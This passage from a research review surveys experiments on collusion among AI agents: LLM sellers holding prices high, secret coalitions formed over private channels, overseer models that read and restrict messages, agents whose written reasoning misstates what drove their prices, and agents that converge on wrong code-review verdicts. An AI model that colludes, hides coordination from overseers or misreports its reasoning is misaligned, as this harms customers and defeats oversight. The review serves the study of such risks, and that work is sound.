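| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices averaged 2.62, so high that they lost customers and profit. Their negative score therefore doesn't mean they were competing. Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Which models were present mattered more, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices.

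Punishment can't explain much of this. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers responded to a rival's new undercutting with a price cut of their own only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this by charging a few hundredths less than their partners and earning more. A larger cut would have raised their profit further. If three sellers charge the joint-profit price of 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting to 1.50. Because the high prices survived with little retaliation, they look more like habit than like the collusion the Q-learning algorithms had learned.

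### Do these agents start with a plan?

Language models are trained on text that includes textbook accounts of oligopoly, a market with few sellers. If every agent learns the same idea of how to treat a rival from that text, much of the coordination happens before the first round. Training would then have lowered coordination costs without changing any payoff.

An early experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) fits this idea. In Lee's description, two language-model firms each decided how much of two products to make, and each could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival made more cheaply. The cost difference offered an obvious way to divide the market. But the firms also had persistent memory, as *Institutional AI* (2026) points out, so they could have learned the division during play. Withdrawing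 from a product that a rival makes more cheaply can also be sensible without any understanding between the firms.

Opening prices are more direct evidence, because agents choose them before they observe the market. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Training had given copies of each model a shared starting price, so they coordinated without communicating, like Schelling's travellers choosing the post office. Both prices were above 2.05, which would have maximised the sellers' joint profit. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

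Whatever plan the agents have, their pricing still depends on their incentives. DeepSeek agents with exactly the same training colluded when patient and priced competitively when myopic. A ready-made plan could therefore explain how patient sellers coordinated on high prices within 200 rounds, but it doesn't explain their incentive to do so.

Training might also have affected the agents' incentives. A model trained on many warnings about ruinous price wars may avoid them even when undercutting would pay. It would then be weighing payoffs differently, without planning anything. Inserting sentences into the agents' notes can't separate these explanations, because the sentences direct an agent's behaviour whatever its reasons. Training otherwise identical models with and without texts about oligopoly would show whether such texts matter at all. Fish and colleagues treat the texts' role as an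 open question, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents. They also say that published research and court cases on price-fixing may make future models more likely to collude.

Agents' own statements don't settle how they set prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine language models with the prices they set. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misdescribed which factors drove its prices. An agent that writes about avoiding a price war may therefore be right about its aim but wrong about how it chose its price.

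## What happens when agents are given a way to talk?

The pricing agents described so far could only watch each other's prices and sales. A message channel lets them tell each other what they intend to do, which lowers coordination costs without changing the payoffs. If coordination costs were limiting collusion, prices should rise once agents can send messages. In laboratory markets with human players, prices rise a lot when the players can communicate.

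### What talking does for people

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had students in Exeter act as firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm at any price up to 100. Firms that tied for the lowest price shared the customers, and supplying them cost nothing. Competition should push the price down to 0 or 1. Most groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

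| Firms | Patience needed to collude | Average price in silence | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The price rose in all 24 markets. Firms in four-firm markets gained the most from talking, because those in two-firm markets already kept prices fairly high without it. This may make real cartels hard to predict. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) points out that firms that can collude without talking have less reason to set up a cartel.

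The eight-firm result is harder to explain with the model. After round 20 of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6, or about 0.83, which is too low for eight firms to sustain collusion in the model. Talk still raised their price by 54, whereas Boczoń and colleagues found that chat had no effect when cooperation was barely sustainable. Talk may have worked here because Fonseca and Normann guaranteed the first 20 rounds. A perfectly calculating player would reason backwards from the uncertain rounds and never collude, but the students evidently didn't reason this way. Their collusion did weaken, however, and the eight-firm price averaged only 38.7 in the last five rounds with talk.

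Some groups of four firms could talk in the first phase but not in the second. Their price averaged 89.0 with talk and was still 67.0 after the channel closed, compared with 6.0 in groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain this, because groups of four that stayed silent in both phases averaged only 5.7 in the second. The result fits a one-time coordination cost, since firms that had agreed on a price could mostly keep to it without further messages.

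Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, looked at what the messages have to contain. Their game has two periods. In the first, two players earn 60 each if both charge a high price, but a player who undercuts with a medium price earns 114. In the second, they earn 120 each if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low, and neither gains by moving alone from any of these outcomes. Players can therefore use the second period to punish cheating in the first:

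| First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge high | Both choose high | 180 |
| Cheat with medium | Both choose medium | 204 |
| Cheat with medium | Both choose low | 144 |

Only the threat of the low price makes cheating unprofitable. After ten rounds without communicating, with a new partner each round, just 4 per cent of players chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave some players a menu of first-period proposals. The share choosing the high price jumped at once, but was almost zero ten rounds later. A longer menu, which also let players say how they would respond to cheating, did little better, with 12 per cent choosing the high price at the end. Players could have threatened the low price, but the punishments they specified were too mild. When players could chat freely before each game, 72 per cent chose the high price in the final round.

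Players who received an explicit threat of the low price were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, while receiving a promise of good behaviour made no detectable difference. The payoffs that made the threat effective also existed in the silent rounds, but chat let players tell each other how they would use them. Andres likewise found in another experiment that talk raised prices only when it was very explicit about what the cartel would do.

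Cooper and Kühn also let some pairs chat again between the two periods. In theory this should destroy collusion, because after any cheating both players do better to forgive and choose high, so a player who foresees this can cheat without fear of punishment. These pairs did forgive more often, yet they colluded the most. One reason may be that victims told the cheats off, which they did in 57 per cent of conversations after cheating. If people dislike being told off, a channel also changes the incentives, because victims can use it to punish cheats. It is unknown whether being told off has any such effect on a language model.

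### Sellers in a double auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave language-model sellers a channel to talk to each other. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. When a bid is at least as high as an asking price, the two trade at the midpoint. The five sellers and five buyers all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and traded metal. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds.

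In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message a round, which they read before the next round. In another ten, sellers could not send messages. Further sessions also let sellers send messages, and added a message from the boss, an overseer, or both.

| Condition | Average price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | 613 | about 80 |
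| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | 451 | about 45 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | 365 | about 60 |
| Messages and boss | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | 378 | about 25 |
| Messages, boss and overseer | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | 450 | about 30 |

(The last column divides total profit by the profit on a trade at the average price, so it is only approximate.)

The channel raised the average price by 2.81, though the intervals with and without it overlap. The choice of language model mattered about as much. In a separate comparison where all sellers had the channel, those running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold for 2.81 less than those running GPT-4.1.

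Sellers with the channel also earned less, because they made far fewer trades. If all five had sold one lot every round at 90, they would have earned 1,500 in total. The students' customers bought automatically at any price up to 100, but these buyers were agents too and could hold out for lower prices. The messages seem to have helped the sellers agree on prices that buyers often wouldn't pay, so making coordination easier doesn't guarantee that agents will benefit from it.

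Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' valuation of 100, which splits the gains from trade evenly. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone can trade at any price in that range, so competition could also produce other prices. An average price slightly above 90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

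The sellers' reasoning gives stronger evidence. A second language model rated it for signs of coordination on a scale from 1 to 4, without seeing the messages, and the ratings were clearly higher when the sellers had the channel. Even this measure may overstate the effect, because a seller's notes can discuss messages it has received. The channel could therefore raise the ratings without changing how the sellers set prices.

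*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. The instructions explained how to send messages but suggested no use for them. A language model then rated the logs for illegal conduct on a ten-point scale. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent with Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent with Grok 4, both made by xAI. These results show that many models will propose fixing prices if they can talk, but not how much the talk changed prices, because there was no comparison with games that had no channel. In games where agents could not message others on their own side of the market, some sellers made deals with individual buyers to shut out rival sellers. The available channel therefore affected whom they colluded with, even though the profit motive was the same.

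### A message from the boss

In Agrawal and colleagues' market, the boss told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its trades and that a seller would be "decommissioned" if it failed to maintain healthy margins. This message raised the average price by 5.74, about twice as much as the communication channel did, but the experiment can't show that incentives matter more than communication.

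The message changed the stakes described to the sellers but not the market's payoffs, since a lot still cost 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. That counts as a change in incentives if the sellers gave weight to the threat, and their prices suggest they did. But it need not be an incentive to *cooperate*. If a seller is judged on its average price, selling at a low price hurts its score and missing a sale does not, so it has reason to hold out for a high price even if it ignores the other sellers. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers under this pressure may have kept prices high without colluding.

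Sessions with the boss's message but no channel would test this, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't run any. The overseer conditions offer limited evidence because they changed both causes at once. The sellers were warned in their instructions that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded, which added a threatened penalty. The overseer, another language model, read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, it limited all of them to five-character messages for the rest of the session, which nearly closed the channel. The drop in price to 86.24 therefore can't be assigned to either cause.

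With the boss's message as well, the overseer made almost no difference, and the price stayed at 96.16. If the overseer restricted messages in those sessions too, the sellers kept prices high with very little communication. One would expect this of sellers who were each protecting their own score, but it would also be consistent with sellers who had already reached an agreement, like the students who kept prices high after their channel closed.

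### A private channel inside a team

Unlike sellers, who are supposed to compete, agents on a team are supposed to help each other. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two members of a team would start to favour themselves if they could talk privately. The paper cites the OpenAI agents of 2026, which coordinated through a message board, as an example of the danger.

In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims one job from a shared list. A job costs an agent less if it suits the engineer's skills. The team scores more for completing many high-priority jobs, and loses points for high costs and for two agents claiming the same job. All the agents talk on a shared channel. In the test condition, two agents picked at random also get a private one.

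Nakamura and colleagues use regret to detect favouritism in the agents' actions. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the two agents with the private channel could have earned 1 more each, and the others could have earned 4 more on average, the pair's advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. A positive advantage means that the pair came closer to its best available choices than the rest of the team did.

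An advantage isn't necessarily collusion, because it may harm nobody. Two agents that privately agree not to claim the same job may lower their own regret and also help the team. Nakamura and colleagues print a message of this kind as an example of collusion without instructions. In it, an agent claims a job that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicates.

Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 language models in three conditions. In the control, all agents used the shared channel. In the second condition, two agents also had a private channel, with no suggestion about how to use it. In the third, they had the private channel and an instruction to maximise their joint reward as members of a secret coalition. A language model also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

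| Compared with the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage was larger | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose conversations scored at least 1 point higher | 10.5% (2 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |

The 57.9 per cent is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because about half the models would show a larger advantage by chance even if it did nothing. Nineteen coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. They produce 15 or more only 1 per cent of the time, so the figure for instructed pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

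The significance tests in the appendix support this reading. With the private channel alone, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. That increase is statistically significant but small on a six-point scale, and part of it may come from the privacy itself, because one of the three sets of rating instructions lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion.

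GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. It showed a large advantage in the main test, so Nakamura and colleagues increased its random set-ups from 10 to 50. Its advantage then averaged 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Because they picked this model for its high score, they treat the result as exploratory.

The second and third conditions both had the private channel, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of an incentive. The channel alone didn't reliably change agents' behaviour, while adding an instruction to favour the pair usually did. But the instruction also told each agent that it belonged to a secret coalition, which implied that its partner did too. In the earlier model, the instruction therefore removes doubt about the partner as well as making joint action more attractive. Nakamura and colleagues also didn't test the instruction without a private channel in this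 comparison, so their results don't show whether instructed pairs needed one.

### Plans that agents didn't carry out

Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Instructed agents running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, discussed favouring themselves but gained little. To test whether other agents had claimed the best jobs first, the researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else. The colluders' results hardly improved, because they failed to take the better jobs available.

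Across the 19 models, those with the most suspicious conversations were not the ones whose pairs gained the most. The correlation was slightly negative with and without the instruction, but indistinguishable from zero in both cases. Someone who read only the messages would therefore count plans that produced no gain and miss pairs that gained an advantage despite innocent-looking conversations.

Kimi K2 pairs gained a larger advantage from a simple instruction to maximise their joint reward than from longer instructions to deceive and manipulate the other agents. In a hospital simulation, what the colluders controlled mattered more. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions made up only of departments often failed because they had fewer useful actions to take. A message channel makes it easier to propose a plan, but colluders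 still have to find one that works and be able to carry it out.

### Secrecy or simply more talk?

A private channel gives two agents more room to talk and hides what they say from others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. Extra room lowers coordination costs, while secrecy can also affect incentives by making a penalty from the overseer less likely and making it harder for teammates to respond. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone can read would separate the two effects, since it adds room without secrecy.

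Another of their experiments comes close to this. A monitoring model read the private messages of instructed pairs and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. The pair could still send as many messages as before, but its advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 across 40 paired runs. Secrecy therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for agents that already had a reason to favour themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether the pair gave up its plans or the rest of the team blocked them.

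### Is the channel itself a hint?

Agents given a private channel may take it as a hint to collude. Language models learn to use the tools they are given, so a model that can message its rivals in a market may infer that the experimenter wants a cartel. Agrawal and colleagues expected this and describe the channel as an "implicit nudge", even though their instructions never suggested collusion. If they are right, a channel lowers coordination costs and also changes how agents interpret their task, and so how much weight they give to colluding.

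The same worry applies to experiments on people. Cooper and Kühn gave no advice on how to use the chat, but concede that its purpose was "fairly obvious". Fonseca and Normann argue that a menu of messages about prices reveals more about what the researchers are interested in than free chat does. Yet collusion still collapsed when Cooper and Kühn gave players menus for proposing prices, so a broad hint wasn't enough to sustain it, at least among people.

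An agent's choice to adopt a channel is weaker evidence of a tendency to collude than it seems. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two players had adopted a secret channel. They exchanged about 60 messages a game, and every game contained all the kinds of collusive message the researchers looked for. But a tool for talking secretly to one rival has few uses besides collusion in a competitive game, so offering it may have prompted them to collude.

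The results from *COLOSSEUM* count against a strong version of the objection. Nakamura and colleagues presented the private channel the same way as the public one, and the 19 models' actions didn't reliably change. If a private channel by itself prompted agents to favour each other, they should have done so more consistently. This may not carry over to markets, where agents are already instructed to maximise profit. There, a hint could change how an agent pursues that goal. The hint could also be unnecessary, because price-fixing is an obvious way to raise profits for any agent that can talk to its rivals.

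A channel might give agents the same hint outside the laboratory. A company that lets its pricing agents message a competitor's agents could get the same reaction as a researcher, so the objection doesn't show that such channels are safe. But the remedy depends on why the agents collude. A clear statement of the channel's purpose might stop agents that misread what it is for, whereas agents that collude for profit would need a stronger reason not to. The objection applies less to signals that learning agents develop themselves, since nobody offered them those signals.

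One way to measure how strongly a channel hints at collusion is to open one where agents gain nothing by colluding. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out such a test for sellers who can deceive their buyers. The sellers announce non-binding plans to one another. In one version there are enough buyers for every seller, so theory predicts that the announcements will carry no information and that sellers will ignore them. In the other, buyers are scarce, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which talk could support collusion. Sellers that coordinate in the first version would be responding to the channel itself, or acting on a habit of cooperating with whoever talks to them, since the payoffs give them no reason to collude.

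## Do agents learn to communicate when their interests conflict?

The language-model agents in those experiments already shared a language, so they could use a new channel at once. In research on emergent communication, agents get a channel but no language. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that they start with random settings and no vocabulary. The symbols they can send mean nothing at first, and the agents have to give them meaning through trial and error.

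In a simple case, a sender sees a red or blue light, and a receiver who can't see it has to press the matching button. The sender can transmit symbol 1 or symbol 2, and both agents earn a point if the receiver presses the right button. Suppose the sender happens to send 1 for red and the receiver presses red. The reward makes both slightly more likely to repeat what they did, and each further success strengthens the habit of using 1 to mean red. The opposite code would work just as well, so chance determines which one they learn.

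Now suppose the sender earns a point only when the receiver presses the wrong button. As soon as the receiver starts to treat 1 as red, the sender does better by sending 1 for blue, so no meaning lasts. Learning a code is a coordination cost, but agents have a reason to learn one only if they gain from understanding each other. Most pairs of agents fall between these two cases because their interests partly overlap.

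### How much can a biased sender say?

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when a sender knows something a receiver needs to know. Suppose a job needs t hours of computing time, and every value of t from 0 to 100 is equally likely. One agent knows t and requests time from a second agent. The second agent wants to allocate exactly t hours, but the requester wants t + 5. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the allocation and the amount it wants.

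If the allocator believed every number, the requester would always add 5. The allocator would then learn to subtract 5, the requester would add more, and exact numbers would stop being informative.

Vaguer messages can be stable. Suppose the requester says "small" for jobs under 13.3 hours, "medium" for jobs up to 46.7 hours and "large" for anything longer. The allocator responds with the middle of the range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3 hours. A requester whose job needs exactly 13.3 hours wants 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30, so it has no preference between "small" and "medium". With any shorter job it prefers to say "small", because 6.7 hours is closer to what it wants than 30. When the requester wants five hours more than the job needs, no set of more than three categories is stable.

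| Extra hours the requester wants | Most categories a stable code can have | Typical error in the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 hours |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 hours |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

A code with one category conveys nothing, so the allocator always gives 50 hours. The other rows show the best the agents can do. At any level of bias, they can also get stuck in a state where the receiver ignores messages, because the sender then has no reason to make them informative.

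### A negotiation with meaningless symbols

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each round had up to five of each item, and each agent had a hidden value, from 0 to 10, for one unit of each. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the round by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a random limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing. The limit was random because, with a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait and then make a lopsided last offer that its partner had to accept.

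In some conditions, the agents could also exchange non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols. Cao and colleagues could hide each agent's proposals from the other, but an accepted proposal still determined how the items were divided. Selfish agents earned the value of the items they received, while agents with a joint reward earned the total value that both received.

| Share of the highest possible joint value | Selfish agents | Agents with a joint reward |
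|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Free symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Free symbols and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Free symbols didn't help the selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues tested what the messages revealed by training a separate program to predict the agents' hidden values from them. When the agents had a joint reward, the program predicted the second agent's values correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance, but the first agent's only 26 per cent of the time. The second agent had therefore become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, both figures were close to chance.

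Both kinds of agent had the same channel and differed only in their reward. Under the sorting rule, this difference is a change in incentives, and it determined whether the channel carried any information. The benefit of communicating was small because agents with a joint reward already did well without it, but the symbols let these agents recover four-fifths of the value they had been losing.

The codes also didn't carry over well between partners. In one community, five agents learned to communicate with the same partner, yet each pair used the symbols differently. The correlations between pairs' usage ranged from −0.22 to 0.27. An agent with a new partner would therefore have to repeat much of the work of learning a code.

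The selfish agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't punish a partner for lying. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would make talk more credible. Their result is therefore little evidence about agents that deal with each other for a long time, as most colluders do. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni, cites similar failures in games that last many steps, where selfish agents' individual rewards conflict with the group's.

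### Varying the degree of conflict

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, tested seven levels of conflict between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees its target, a point on a circle, and sends a symbol. The receiver then picks a point, and each agent loses more the further that point is from its own target. The receiver's target is a fixed angle away from the sender's, and this angle sets the level of conflict. At 0° the two agents have the same target, and at 180° anything that helps one hurts the other.

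The agents communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, and hardly at all from 120° upwards. This may be because the sender gains less from being understood when the angle is larger. If the receiver ignores the messages, its choice is on average 90° from each target. If it understands them perfectly, it picks its own target and misses the sender's by the full angle. Being understood therefore cuts the sender's average error from 90° to 30° when the targets are 30° apart. At 120° the sender would do better to send meaningless messages, because being understood raises its average error from 90° to 120°.

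Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents can learn to communicate when they share only some interests, even with standard learning methods. Cao and colleagues had earlier concluded that agents need to be cooperative for language to emerge. The newer finding is closer to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which talk becomes vaguer as interests diverge and stops only when the conflict is large.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game but couldn't reproduce the earlier result for the free channel, so the contrast between selfish agents and those with a joint reward needs more evidence. In their version, the agent that moved first learned to hide its proposal. Selfish agents did communicate after the researchers changed the rule for ending a negotiation. The researchers concluded that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. Selfish agents can meet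 that condition, as sellers often do when both would profit from a higher price.

A message can also benefit only its sender, which Noukhovitch and colleagues treat as manipulation. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a team of agents that had learned to share information while covering an area together. The researchers then retrained one agent to maximize only its own coverage. When it shared an area with the others, it learned messages that increased its own coverage and reduced theirs. When it had a separate area, and so no reason to mislead the others, it learned no such messages, although it could still communicate with them.

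Conflict with outsiders affects communication differently from conflict between the agents themselves. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that rivalry between teams helped communication develop faster within each team. Colluding agents are in a similar position if they share an interest that conflicts with that of their customers or overseer.

### Messages that look meaningful but change nothing

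Even if messages reveal what an agent is about to do, other agents may not be using them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on one-round games whose payoffs changed at random. The agents' interests partly overlapped, and each could send a symbol before acting. After training, an agent's symbol helped predict its next action, so an observer might have thought the agents were announcing their plans.

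Lowe and colleagues then changed the symbols to see whether the listener would act differently. The change had practically no effect in 89 per cent of games with two actions to choose from, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

They also trained agents whose messages were all replaced by random symbols before delivery, so the messages couldn't help anyone coordinate. The symbols these agents chose were still about as closely related to their actions as those of ordinary agents. On a measure where 0 means that a symbol reveals nothing about the sender's next action, these agents scored 0.198 and ordinary agents scored 0.202.

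Each agent's symbols were related to its actions because the researchers had built it to choose both with the same network layers. As those layers learned to separate situations that called for different actions, the symbols came to differ too. With a separate network for symbols, the score fell to 0.028. Listeners had little use for the symbols because they could see the payoffs and predict the other agent's action about as well without them.

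Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for sending informative messages and "positive listening" for responding to them. Collusion through messages requires both. In the negotiation experiment, the program that guessed hidden values tested only for signalling. However, the agents with a joint reward also achieved more when they had the channel, which strengthens the evidence for communication.

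Closing a channel after training isn't a reliable test of whether an agent uses the messages it receives. A neural network may perform worse just because it has never seen a blank message, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Replacing a message with another that the agent might plausibly have received avoids this problem.

### Agents that already share a language

Language models learn the same human languages in training, so they don't need to invent a code. This removes one coordination cost but not the conflict of interest. The sender and receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model also understand each other perfectly, but a biased sender still can't convey exact information.

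Further training can still change how language models communicate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewarding agents for messages that improve task performance, but adds that developers usually want those messages to stay readable to people.

Language models can also reach a compromise without exchanging messages. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* with a bargaining game on a nine-by-nine board. Each player has a square, and disks of different values lie around them. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of it. Each player would score highest by getting every disk, but if both claim them all, both lose on every disk.

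One experiment combined the choices of GPT-oss-120B, a freely available OpenAI model, with choices that students had made in an earlier study. The model and a student together earned about 61 points over ten games, while two students earned 51. The model played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. Telling it to maximise its own payoff didn't raise its score, which averaged 27.3 points with that instruction and 28.5 without it. Sellers could use the same obvious rule to divide customers by location without discussing it.

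### Matching without a reason to match

Players in that game gain by agreeing. Aharon and colleagues also tested whether models agree when they gain nothing by it. They used multiple-choice questions from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as a choice between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. One version only asked players to pick an option, and their earnings didn't depend on anyone else's choice. Another paid players only if they chose the same option as an unseen partner.

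A score of 1 in the table means two players match as often as they would by choosing at random, and a score of 2 means they match twice as often.

| Nottingham questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Rewarded only for matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Without the incentive, people matched only slightly more often than chance, and the incentive raised their score by 82 per cent. Meta's Llama models already matched more than twice as often as chance without it, and it raised their score by only 13 per cent. The score of Alibaba's Qwen models rose by 8 per cent. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. Similarity therefore lowers coordination costs even when the payoffs and the channel stay the same.

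Some of this matching may be less useful than it looks, because the models often chose the first option on the list and the researchers used only three random orders for each question. Agents that see their options in different orders would match less often. More reasoning didn't improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option.

The models also choose differently from people. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. On the Nottingham questions that rewarded matching, mixing people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B gave a score 0.87 lower than for people alone. An overseer who relies on intuition may therefore fail to predict what a group of models will agree on.

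### Conventions in larger groups

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied how groups of agents settle on a shared name. Agents met in pairs, each proposed a name, and they scored points if the names matched. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A before they had met anyone, a habit they shared from training, and the groups settled on it.

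In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can strengthen or reverse agents' initial preferences, or create new ones, depending on the size of the group. Testing a single agent may therefore not reveal which convention a large group will adopt.

*Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied agents that got no reward for matching each other's choices. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes the published version of the study, which tested ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. Agents took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

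Most models tended to follow the majority. If m is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, the probability that an agent chooses A is roughly

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the group. Suppose 60 per cent choose A, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.77, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is at β = 1.

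Agents follow the majority less strongly as groups get larger, which limits how many agents can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit rose steeply with language ability, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups.

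The agents in this experiment could see everyone's choices, so coordinating took very little effort, and they had nothing to gain or lose from it. De Marzo told Öz that the study shows only a basic ingredient of coordination, and that it didn't test whether agents can work together on complex tasks. Following the majority could still harm an overseer. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a follow-up study found that groups of agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. If several agents review the same code and can see one another's verdicts, they might all approve a fault that most would have caught alone, even though none of them would benefit.

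### When incentives change coordination costs

The experiments on emergent communication show that the coordination cost k sometimes depends on the payoffs, although the earlier model treats them as independent. Agents that gain from understanding each other may develop a code that lowers k for later agreements.

In the worked example, raising the payoff from collusion to 12 wasn't enough to make the agents collude, because an agreement cost 15. Suppose they had first trained as a team with a joint reward and learned a code that cut this cost to 5. They would then collude at a payoff of 12, and the joint reward would have been the incentive that led them to lower the cost.

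To separate the effects of the code and the shared reward, an experimenter could scramble the agents' messages while keeping the payoffs fixed. If collusion stops, the code was helping to sustain it. The experimenter could also keep the code and return the agents to separate rewards. If they still collude, the shared reward led them to develop the code but is no longer necessary. Coordination may therefore remain easier even after the incentive that made it so is removed.

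Similarity between models causes a different problem because similar agents may collude without a channel that could be closed or a reward that could be removed. The matching experiments show only that similar agents can easily arrive at the same plan, because those agents had no reason to cheat. Keeping to a plan is harder when an agent can gain by breaking it. For example, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 set competitive prices when both were myopic. A worker and a checker that earn nothing extra by reporting each other don't have that incentive to cheat, so similarity could make collusion much easier for them than for rival sellers.

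## What happens when the payoffs of learning agents are changed?

The communication experiments mostly held payoffs fixed and changed what agents could tell each other. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in the same environment, often put agents in a social dilemma and change the payoffs instead. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate.

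### Apples and wolves

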